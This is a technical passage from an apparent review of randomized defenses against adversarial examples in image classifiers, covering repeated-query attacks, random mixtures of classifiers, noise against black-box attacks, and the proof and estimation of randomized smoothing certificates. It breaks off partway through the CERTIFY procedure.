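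The last row depends on the model's simplicity. In one dimension, with a single cut point and noise that is symmetric once the cut has moved, a vote has to reproduce the original classifier. A neural network's decision boundary curves through thousands of dimensions, so a vote over an image's neighborhood can differ from the network's own answer and is sometimes more robust, as in Cao and Gong's experiment with handwritten digits. The model shows how a noise defense can look robust while making more errors under attack, but it does not rule out a benefit from voting.

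### Resending the same image

Randomness also gives an attacker more than one chance. If a defense classifies an image correctly with probability p on each query, and the draws are independent, it classifies the image correctly on all N queries with probability pᴺ. A defense that is right 99% of the time gets through 100 queries without an error only 37% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

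A deterministic version of the same defense reuses one set of random draws, so it gives the same answer every time. On a single query the two versions are equally accurate on average, but only the random one gets worse when the query is repeated.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who uses no gradients and only resubmits the same image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped the answers into votes of n draws, and counted an image as misclassified once any vote was wrong. The randomized version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's at every n they tried, including 100. Votes with more draws vary less, which slows the decline, but an image stays at risk if the base classifier's answers are nearly tied.

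Lucas and colleagues tested whether reusing the same draws makes gradient attacks easier by running PGD against random and fixed-seed versions of three defenses. (A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random values, so resetting it produces the same noise each time.) The two versions of smoothing were equally accurate under attack with about five or more draws. An energy-based defense, which adds noise once and then refines the image by a fixed procedure, scored nearly the same either way, even with one draw. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's robustness to these attacks comes from combining answers from around the image, and that these answers don't require fresh noise.

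DiffPure, by contrast, scored 67% with one seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. Alternating among three seeds matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point difference between one seed and full randomness is hard to interpret, because the attack was weak by later standards and fresh noise may just have made its gradients harder to follow.

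Lucas and colleagues point out that a fixed, known seed voids smoothing's certificate, which depends on estimating the smoothed classifier g from noise that is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the draws in advance can choose an image to suit them, and the vote is then no longer a fair estimate of g's prediction. However, PGD did no better with that knowledge once the vote used five draws.

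*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a partial theoretical reason to expect that a randomized classifier loses little in practice if it draws its noise values once and keeps them. According to its theorem, this fixed classifier will, with high probability over the initial draw, perform nearly as well as the random one if the number of values grows at least logarithmically with the number of options open to the attacker. The result covers average loss over a distribution of data and does not provide a certified radius for a particular image.

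A deterministic version is also easier to check. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and test a grid of points on it. If this grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses on the same slice, the defense probably makes them harder for gradient attacks to find. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts succeeded on every image that any of their methods had shown to be vulnerable. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that others had already broken, it succeeded on 86% of such images and the grid search on 95%. With fresh noise on each query, a wrong answer at a grid point might not recur, so the comparison would be much harder to interpret.

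### Random mixtures of classifiers

The best argument for randomness comes from game theory and applies to a defender who keeps several classifiers and picks one at random for each query, rather than adding noise to the image. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers on some image, but no single change fools both. The attacker always succeeds if the defender always uses the same classifier, but only half the time if the defender chooses by coin flip, because the attacker has to guess which classifier will answer.

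*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theorem. The defender chooses a classifier for a two-class problem, and the attacker then moves data points by a limited distance. The attacker is also penalized, either for each point moved or for the distance. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving every point toward the decision boundary, and the defender then has no better classifier to switch to. With the penalty, the attacker moves only the points that can cross the boundary. This clears each class's points from a strip on its own side, so the defender does better by relabeling the strip. The attacker then needs a new attack, so no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

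Pinot and colleagues then mix the original classifier h₁ with h₂, the best reply to the optimal attack on h₁. If h₁ has a large enough share of the mixture, the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk under attack than h₁ alone. This holds for any deterministic h₁, provided that the attacker is subject to the penalty and does not randomize. The theorem does not specify the size of the improvement. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against h₁, seven after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against a mixture. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later studied the game without restrictions on the attacker and proposed algorithms for learning the best finite mixture.

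Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first, and used the second for 20% of queries. On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. They knew the exact probability of using each network, so they could compute the expected loss without sampling, which made the evaluation appear stronger than the usual EOT attack.

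Evaluating the mixture with PGD on the expected loss still overstated its robustness. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that an attack on the mixture should not maximize the expected loss. For two linear classifiers, the gradient of this loss is a weighted combination of the directions that would fool each one. If the directions differ, the attack steps between them and may fool neither classifier, even when a step straight toward either boundary would succeed half the time. More random restarts made PGD slightly less effective, as one would expect if a higher expected loss does not mean more errors.

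Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It pushes the image toward that classifier's nearest boundary and keeps the push if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. With ResNet-20 networks, a mixture trained by Pinot and colleagues' method scored 61.1% under PGD and 40.7% under ARC, while the adversarially trained network on its own scored 45.7% under PGD. The three scores fell in the same order for all five network designs on CIFAR-10 and for all four datasets, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of using each network and attacked with ARC, the mixture did best when it always used the first network, which means not randomizing.

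This result removes the main experimental support for these mixtures, but it does not refute the theorem, because a trained second network may be far from the ideal reply that the proof uses. It also exposes a gap in standard evaluations, since EOT works for small random variations around one classifier but can fail when the random choice is between classifiers with different weaknesses.

### The conditions for a mixture to win

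Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture beats the classifiers it draws from. For each input, they take the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some change, and subtract the largest probability that the attacker can fool with one change. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin-guessing game. Then

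risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average matching penny gap

where risk means the expected error under the best attack. A mixture beats the best single classifier in the set if and only if its average gap is larger than the amount by which its classifiers' average risk exceeds the best one's. Adding a weak classifier just for variety can therefore make a mixture worse.

In their small example with four data points, the lowest risk any linear classifier can reach is 1/3, and two different classifiers reach it. An even mixture of the two has a gap of 1/12, which lowers the risk to 1/4. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that future defenses could split a task into independent parts, so that a change that fools the model on one part does not fool it on the others.

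This comparison covers only classifiers in the original set, here the linear ones. For two-class problems, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some deterministic classifier outside the set always does at least as well as the mixture. In the example, one such rule answers "class 1" when either linear classifier does, and another does so only when both do. The risks of these two rules average exactly 1/4, so at least one rule is no worse than the mixture. Pinot and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result because their attacker incurs a penalty and the attacker here does not.

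The proof uses thresholds to turn a random classifier into deterministic ones. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "class 1" on input x. Each threshold from 0 to 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" only when h(x) is above the threshold. The random classifier's risk is at least the average risk of these deterministic classifiers, and the best of them can't be worse than the average.

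In an invented case with two images, an attacker can lower h from 0.9 to 0.7 on the first, which is of class 1, and raise it from 0.2 to 0.6 on the second, which is of class 0. A single-draw defense is then wrong 30% of the time on the first image and 60% on the second, or 45% on average. A majority vote, which uses a threshold of 0.5, always gets the second image wrong, so its error is 50%. A threshold of 0.65 gets both images right.

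For a defense that adds noise to the input, the thresholded classifier is a version of randomized smoothing with an adjustable voting rule. So in two-class problems, some smoothed classifier is always at least as robust as the single-draw defense built from the same network and noise. The theorem does not specify which threshold to use.

With more than two classes, a randomized classifier can have higher accuracy under attack than any deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. An attacker can move each point into a region it shares with either neighbor. A deterministic classifier has to assign each shared region to one class. It can protect two points that are not neighbors, but any third point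 would be a neighbor of at least one of them, so its best accuracy under attack is 2/5. A randomized classifier that chooses between the two neighboring classes with equal probability in every shared region has an accuracy of 1/2.

The advantage can be much larger. One example has K points of K different classes, arranged so that every two points share a region but no three do. The best deterministic classifier protects one point, for an accuracy of 1/K, while the random one gets 1/2. The difference approaches 1/2 as K grows.

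Randomness can give such an advantage only if the points conflict in at least one of three patterns. Two points of different classes conflict if they lie close enough for an attacker to move both to the same place. The first pattern is a ring with an odd number of points, at least five, in which each point conflicts with its two neighbors and no other point in the ring. The second is the complement of such a ring, in which each point conflicts with every other point except its two neighbors. The third is a group of points that all conflict with one another but that an attacker could not all move to one place. The third pattern is impossible under the ℓ∞ norm, and none of the three occurs with two classes, which agrees with the 2023 result. If no points conflict, some deterministic classifier is already perfectly robust. These results concern the best possible classifiers for constructed sets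 of points. They do not show how often the patterns occur in image data or whether training would find the right random classifier.

All of these results also measure accuracy on a single query. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues contrast their measure, the long-run average, with the setting of Lucas and colleagues, where the attacker needs only one success in many attempts. The choice of measure can reverse which classifier ranks higher. In the five-point ring, the random classifier is right on one attacked query with probability 1/2, but it is right on two independent queries in a row with probability only 1/4, which is below the deterministic classifier's 2/5. So even where a random choice is provably better on a single query, the defender has to prevent retries or tolerate occasional errors to benefit from it.

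### Attackers who can only send queries

White-box attackers compute gradients from the network's weights. An attacker who can only send images to an online service and read its answers has to estimate the gradients, often by comparing the service's output on an image with its output on a slightly altered copy. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, note that this method assumes the service computes each output from exactly the image the attacker sent, which is no longer true when a defense adds noise to the image.

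The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the attacker shift the image x by μu, where u is a random direction with standard normal entries and μ is a small step. The defense adds independent noise ε₁ and ε₂ to the two queries. If the loss L is roughly linear nearby, the estimated slope is

[L(x + μu + ε₁) − L(x + ε₂)] / μ ≈ ∇L · u + ∇L · (ε₁ − ε₂) / μ

The first term of the sum is the signal the attacker wants, and the second is error. For Gaussian noise of level σ, the error is typically √2 · σ/μ times as large as the signal. If σ is ten times the attacker's step μ, the attacker must repeat the comparison about 200 times to reduce the error to the size of the signal. A larger step reduces the relative error, but the comparison then measures the slope at x less accurately.

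Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, reached the same conclusion in a fuller analysis. The protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's, even when the attacker adapts to the defense. They also fine-tuned the network on noisy images so that it could tolerate more noise without losing accuracy on clean images. Gao and colleagues found that such tuning weakens a defense against white-box attackers. Against query-based attacks, however, it helps by allowing larger noise, which makes each comparison less informative. Byun and colleagues tested small input noise against eight query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report that it stopped most of them with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

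The benefit is greatest when queries are expensive or the service blocks suspicious users. An attacker who finds an image that fools the service on some draws can still resend it. Noise also makes defenses harder to evaluate, as Lucas and colleagues point out. Gradient-free attacks are a standard check for defenses that only hide their gradients, but if noise blocks those attacks too, evaluators learn little from their failure.

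In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations hinder attackers who can make only a few queries. They found no evidence that the transformations work against white-box attackers, except for randomized smoothing, which they value for its certificates. Their paper adds that even an attacker without access to the model may be able to work out which transformations a service applies and average over them on a private copy, unless the service keeps changing them.

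## The proof behind randomized smoothing

Adding Gaussian noise to an image many times produces a cloud of noisy copies around it. A slightly changed image produces a second cloud that overlaps the first, so the base classifier f cannot give completely different answers on the two. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much the answers can differ and used this to calculate how far an attacker must move the image before the majority vote can change.

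### The theorem

Let c_A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of an image x. Write p_A for the probability of c_A and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value of z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. At noise level σ, the smoothed classifier g returns c_A for x + δ whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

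R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The guarantee still holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, which matters because for a neural network one can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

At σ = 0.5, this gives the following radii:

| Share of the vote for the top class (p_A) | Certified radius (R) |
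|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any other, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns c_A almost everywhere, and then no change to the image can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on how f divides the remaining votes. If c_A gets 60% and a single rival gets the other 40%, R is 0.13. If the largest rival gets 10%, R is 0.38. A class can have a positive radius without a majority. For example, R is 0.15 if c_A gets 40% and the runner-up gets 20%.

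The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a neural network of any size or a program that itself makes random choices. Cohen and colleagues consider this essential because it is unclear which regularity conditions, if any, modern networks satisfy.

### The proof for two classes

For a fixed change δ, the noisy copies of the original image follow the distribution N(x, σ²I), and those of the changed image follow N(x + δ, σ²I). We call these the old cloud and the new cloud. We know that f returns c_A on a share p_A of the old cloud, and we want to show that it returns c_A on more than half of the new one.

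Many classifiers give c_A the share p_A of the old cloud. The proof uses the one that gives c_A the smallest share of the new cloud. If that share is above one half, then f also gives c_A more than half of the new cloud, whatever f is.

To find the worst classifier, imagine having to label part of the space c_A. The labelled part must contain a share p_A of the old cloud, but should contain as little of the new cloud as possible. The cheapest points to label are those that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

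exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) )

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product, which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Nothing else about z affects the ratio, and the ratio rises steadily in that direction. The worst classifier therefore starts from the far side, opposite to δ, and labels everything c_A up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It stops when it has covered a share p_A of the old cloud. Along any one direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Call the labelled half of the space S.

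A short exchange argument shows that no other classifier does worse. Suppose f returns c_A on at least a share p_A of the old cloud but disagrees with S somewhere. Let M be the points in S where f does not return c_A, and let O be the points outside S where it does. Because f's share of the old cloud is at least as large as that of S, O must contain at least as much of the old cloud as M does. Let t be the density ratio at the boundary. The ratio is at most t inside S and greater than t outside it, so

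new(O) ≥ t · old(O) ≥ t · old(M) ≥ new(M)

where old(·) and new(·) are the shares of each cloud that a set contains. Replacing M with O therefore cannot reduce c_A's share of the new cloud. The same argument works for a random f if each point counts in proportion to the probability that f returns c_A there.

This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The lemma gives the best rule for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from, given a limit on one kind of error. The rule sets a threshold on the ratio of the two densities, as S does.

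It remains to measure S against the new cloud. The center of the new cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. Dividing by σ gives the number of standard deviations, and therefore

share of the new cloud for c_A ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The right-hand side exceeds one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This condition depends only on the length of δ, so one calculation covers every point in the ball of radius R around x.

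For more than two classes, the proof adds a second half-space at the other end, which contains a share p_B of the old cloud. Its share of the new cloud, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), is the largest share the runner-up could have there. The top class's minimum and the runner-up's maximum are equal when ‖δ‖ equals the R of the full theorem.

### A worked example

Take two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The worst classifier's boundary is at 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 from x, which is the certified radius. If an attacker moves the image by 0.4, the boundary is still 0.24 away, or 0.48 standard deviations, and c_A keeps at least Φ(0.48) = 68.5% of the vote. Other distances give other minimum shares:

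| Size of the change (ℓ2) | Minimum share of the vote for c_A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.2 | 81.1% |
| 0.4 | 68.5% |
| 0.64 | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28. Cohen and colleagues describe this as large random changes drowning out small adversarial ones. But only the part of the noise along δ helps to hide δ, and its standard deviation is 0.5 however many pixels the image has.

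The minimum share also limits the error rate of a single-draw defense that adds the same Gaussian noise, because such a defense returns c_A exactly as often as f labels a noisy copy c_A. If c_A is the right class, no attack that changes the input by 0.4 can make the defense wrong on more than 31.5% of queries. A Gaussian single-draw defense is therefore not purely heuristic if someone has measured p_A. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) develops a guarantee of this kind. It defines the robustness of a classifier with random answers by how much the distribution of those answers can shift, and proves a bound for a broad family of noise distributions that includes the Gaussian.

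The single-draw defense's guarantee covers one query at a time, so it is weak if the attacker can resend the image. The smoothed classifier g is right every time at a distance of 0.4. At 0.8, g is no longer guaranteed to be right, but the single-draw defense is still right on at least 37.5% of queries.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can enlarge the radius using p_A and p_B alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x, but its smoothed classifier g no longer returns c_A after the change. In the two-class case, this base classifier is the half-space classifier from the proof. A method that certified a larger radius from the same information would be wrong about that classifier. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) frames the general problem as a minimum over all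 classifiers consistent with the observed vote.

A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues give an example with one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1, in which f returns class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, class 1 gets 54% of the vote, so the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. But class 1's share is lowest at 0, so it wins the vote everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Widening the interval slightly can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero without changing g's answer anywhere.

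Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) computes the certificate from f's outputs under several noise distributions, while g still uses only one. Each extra measurement rules out some of the worst-case classifiers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses a bound on how quickly f's output can change with the input. This bound excludes the half-space classifier, whose output jumps at the boundary, but the certificate no longer applies to every f.

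### Earlier proofs with smaller radii

Two earlier proofs certified smaller radii for the same smoothed classifier. They also compared the two clouds, but their summary of the difference lost information.

Lecuyer and colleagues used the definition of differential privacy. For changes up to a given size, it provides two constants, β and γ, such that

P(f(x + ε) = c) ≤ e^β · P(f(x + δ + ε) = c) + γ

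for every class c, and also with the two images swapped. Applying the inequality once to the top class and once to the runner-up shows that the vote cannot change if

p_A > e^{2β} · p_B + (1 + e^β) · γ

A standard result on Gaussian noise links β and γ to σ and ‖δ‖. The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that satisfies the condition. Because the inequality has to hold for every possible set of outputs with the same two constants, it is loose for the one set that matters.

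Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For the two clouds, the divergence of order α is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Passing both clouds through f cannot increase it. Li and colleagues then calculated the smallest divergence that could put a different class in the lead, namely

−log( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2 · [ (p_A^{1−α} + p_B^{1−α}) / 2 ]^{1/(1−α)} )

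As long as the divergence between the clouds is below this value, the vote cannot change. Choosing the best α gives the radius.

In the worked example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the three proofs give:

| Proof | Basis of the comparison | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | Differential privacy | 0.20 |
| Li and colleagues | Rényi divergence | 0.52 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Worst-case classifier | 0.64 |

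All three rows use the same network, noise and votes. A change of size 0.6 could never have altered the answer, but nobody had proved this before 2019. Cullen and colleagues list the same three approaches in their 2025 review of certificates and rate the worst-case approach as the best performing.

### The result as a limit on slope

Two papers from 2019 restated the theorem in a form that many later papers use. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over Gaussian noise around x. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved that

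| Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) | ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ

A function that can change by at most L times the distance moved is called L-Lipschitz, so Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz.

To prove it, Salman and colleagues bound the slope of ĥ at a point where its value is p. The half-space is again the extreme case, with a slope of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 50% can change at a rate of at most 0.80 per unit of distance. The limit falls to 0.35 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%, so a nearly unanimous vote can only change slowly at first. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share replaces these varying limits with a single limit of 1/σ.

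The rescaling matters in practice. A certificate based on the steepest possible slope throughout would give a radius of 0.50 in the worked example, and at most 0.63 at this noise level even for a unanimous vote.

The factor of one half in the theorem also follows from the slope limit. For the top two classes to swap places, the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) has to close. A change of length ‖δ‖ can lower the first by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the second by at most the same amount, so ‖δ‖ must be at least σ/2 times the gap.

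Because h need not be a vote, the result also covers classifiers that average a network's class probabilities. Liu and colleagues' 2017 network averages probabilities over noisy copies, so it has a certified radius without switching to a majority vote. Levine and colleagues used the result to guarantee that one output of a smoothed function stays above another, which is useful for ranking the pixels that influenced a decision.

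*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on their slope, compares these networks with randomized smoothing. Their layers are designed to enforce the limit, which allows an exact certificate. Smoothing enforces a limit by averaging, which works for any base classifier, and the limit depends only on σ, but the certificate then has to rely on sampling.

### Why the disputes over attacks do not arise

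*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke a series of published defenses, calls those with random elements "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Evaluators of these defenses disagree about how to run the attack and how to score it. An attack is only a way of choosing δ, and the theorem covers every δ shorter than R, including any that a future method might find.

Evaluators first have to choose how many random draws to average before each attack step. In tests of *DRIFT* (2025), a defense based on random filters, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at the smallest ℓ∞ limit and by about 19 at the two largest. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 6 points, so more draws might have lowered it further. A certificate already covers the perturbation δ that an attacker would find with unlimited draws.

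Evaluators also disagree about how good the averaged gradient is. Liu and Wei compared EOT gradients for diffusion purifiers with gradients computed using the exact random draws of the test. The average correlation was only 0.17, and they concluded that EOT acts more like an attack transferred from a different model. Other evaluators treat EOT as the standard way to get correct gradients. The smoothed classifier g is defined by the whole noise distribution, so there are no specific test draws for an attacker to match. A poor gradient might still make an attack on g fail, but the proof does not depend on failed attacks.

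An attack with too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, can also make a defense look stronger than it is. But the steps only determine which points in the permitted region the attacker tries, and the theorem applies to every point in that region.

Many random defenses also include operations without usable derivatives. Evaluators have replaced these operations with the identity function, learned imitations or shortened processes, with very different results. The proof does not use f's derivatives, only the share of noisy copies on which f returns each class. Making f's gradients hard to compute therefore does not help the designer, because it does not raise p_A.

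The choice of loss caused a dispute about smoothing itself. Cohen and colleagues had attacked their own smoothed classifiers by maximizing the average loss over noisy copies. Salman and colleagues argued that this was the wrong objective. Let F(x)_y be the probability that the network gives to the right class y. The two objectives are

average loss: E[ −log F(x + δ + ε)_y ]

loss of the average: −log E[ F(x + δ + ε)_y ]

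Attacks with the first objective look for a change that still fools the base classifier after noise is added. Attacks with the second lower the averaged probability that decides the smoothed classifier's answer. The second kind grew stronger as Salman and colleagues raised the number of noise draws per step to 128, although with a single draw it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. The better attack lowered the measured accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models but not their certified accuracy, because certified accuracy does not depend on an attack.

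Finally, evaluators of a random defense must decide what counts as a successful attack. The defense might answer from one draw, take a vote, average the network's scores, or reject any image on which the draws disagree. Gao and colleagues note that the number of draws in published defenses ranges from 1 to 500 or more. The definition of g settles this in advance, because g has one answer for each image and an attack succeeds only if that answer changes.

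A heuristic defense can adopt such a definition too. *Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes a purifier that cleans images through many small random updates. The paper defines the defense's answer by the average score over all possible cleanings, and argues that evaluators should declare an attack successful only after averaging the scores from enough cleanings. This settles how to judge an attack, but the evidence for the purifier's robustness still consists of failed attacks, because no bound limits how far the average can move when the image changes.

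### What kind of noise the proof needs

The proof relies on knowing how the distribution of noisy copies shifts when the image changes by δ. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states the general version. For any noise distribution, the worst classifier returns c_A wherever the density of the new distribution divided by the density of the old one is below some threshold. The threshold must give this region the observed probability p_A under the old distribution. The region's probability under the new distribution is then the minimum probability of c_A. This calculation requires the density ratio, and certifying a radius also requires finding the worst δ within it. Gaussian noise makes the worst δ easy to find because only the length of δ matters. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows in its review of the method that the minimum then has a simple formula.

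The clouds must also overlap. Suppose an "image" is a single number, and a defense adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to it at random. An input of 0.50 becomes 0.40 or 0.60, while an input of 0.55 becomes 0.45 or 0.65. The two pairs have no value in common, so a unanimous vote at 0.50 guarantees nothing at 0.55, because f could be right on both values in the first pair and wrong on both in the second.

Uniform noise from a cube around the image, which Cao and Gong used for their vote, is an intermediate case. Changing one pixel's value by a tenth of the cube's width shifts the cube so that 90% of it still overlaps the original. Even the worst classifier can then lose only the votes from the other 10%, so a vote share of 90% can fall no lower than 80%. Changing two pixels by the same amount leaves an overlap of 0.9² = 81%, and changing 100 leaves less than 0.003%. A certificate for this noise is therefore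 possible, but it shrinks quickly as the change spreads over more pixels. Other noise distributions suit other norms. For example, Li and colleagues give a formula for Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the individual changes.

This method gives no certificate for BaRT's mixture of image transformations. BaRT's randomness comes mostly from choosing which transformations to apply, in what order and, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes, with what settings. For a given image, these choices give a thin set of possible outputs in a space of many thousands of dimensions. A slightly changed image gives another such set, and there is no reason to expect the two to overlap much. The density ratio also has no known formula. Without one, we can't rule out that the worst classifier consistent with the vote at x is wrong on every output for x + δ.

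BaRT sometimes adds noise, but this is not enough for a certificate. A random draw may leave the noise out, or add it only after earlier transformations may have enlarged δ. Lecuyer and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem when they placed noise after a network's first layer. They had to limit how much that layer could enlarge a change and scale the noise to match. A certificate for BaRT would need such a limit for every transformation that can come before the noise.

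Whether a defense has a certificate therefore depends on the order of operations. If it adds Gaussian noise to the image first and then applies BaRT's transformations, the transformations become part of f, which can be any random function. A majority vote over the results has a certified radius, though the transformations may shrink it by lowering p_A. DiffPure also starts by adding Gaussian noise. It scales the image down slightly as it does so, but this only changes the effective noise level. A majority vote over DiffPure's predictions would therefore have a certified ℓ2 radius, although most of its published scores are for ℓ∞ attacks.

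This works only if everything after the noise depends on the noisy image alone. Lecuyer and colleagues state this condition for their own network, whose later layers must not have access to the original input. GDMP, the purifier that steers its denoising toward the input image, violates the condition, so the attacker's change can reach the output without passing through the noise.

The noise distribution must also stay the same when the image changes. A designer might want to use more noise on images that tolerate it, but an attacker could then influence the noise level by changing the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary by dividing the space of images into regions with a constant noise level in each, and extends the slope limit to that case.

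### Linear classifiers and the source of the benefit

For a two-class linear classifier f, the smoothed classifier g is the same as f. The classifier f returns the sign of w·x + b, so its decision boundary is flat. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, more than half of the noise distribution centered at x lies on the same side of the boundary as x, and the majority vote returns f(x).

The certificate is exact in this case. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so the vote share is

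p_A = Φ( |w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖) )

Substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives back |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The noise level σ cancels because more noise makes the vote closer but also makes each unit of Φ⁻¹(p_A) correspond to a greater distance.

This agrees with Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional model, in which a vote over many draws restored the original classifier and removed the apparent gain from noise. Once retraining has corrected for the shifted noise, the base classifier in that model returns the sign of x. For an input of 0.8 and σ = 1, the vote share is Φ(0.8) = 78.8% and the certified radius is 0.8, which equals the distance to the boundary. Across all inputs, the share that is both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 is Φ(0.5) = 69.1%, the same as the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack. The theorem here certifies robustness that the undefended classifier already had, so a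 certificate does not imply that smoothing added any.

Smoothing can add robustness when the base classifier's boundary is irregular. Suppose inputs are again single numbers and f is right everywhere except between 0.05 and 0.15. An attacker starting from x = 0 can fool f with a change of just over 0.05. With noise of σ = 0.5, only 8% of noisy copies land in the bad interval, so the right class gets 92% of the vote and g has a certified radius of 0.71. An attacker on f would exploit small pockets of error near the image, but the vote outweighs them. Smoothing cannot help when half of the neighborhood belongs to the wrong class.

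The theorem also clarifies Gao and colleagues' argument that training a network to tolerate the noise removes the protection. A network that tolerates blurring may give the same answer on blurred and unblurred copies of x but a different answer on x + δ, because the blurred copies of x and x + δ need not overlap. Gaussian noise produces overlapping sets of copies, so a network that classifies noisy copies of x more consistently has a larger certified radius around x.

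Their finding that training on noisy images made attacks on a Gaussian defense more successful is compatible with this. A network that has never seen noisy images may give the same wrong answer on most of them. This makes it hard for an attacker to get a different class of their choosing, and the theorem may even certify the wrong answer within a large radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so the base classifier has to learn to recognize noisy images before smoothing is useful.

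## Estimating the certificate by sampling

The radius formula depends on p_A, the top class's share of the vote. For a neural network, one can only estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives two procedures. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, while PREDICT returns only a class and needs far fewer copies.

### CERTIFY

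The inputs are an image x, the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and a failure probability α. Cohen and colleagues normally used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Make n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each and count the classes.
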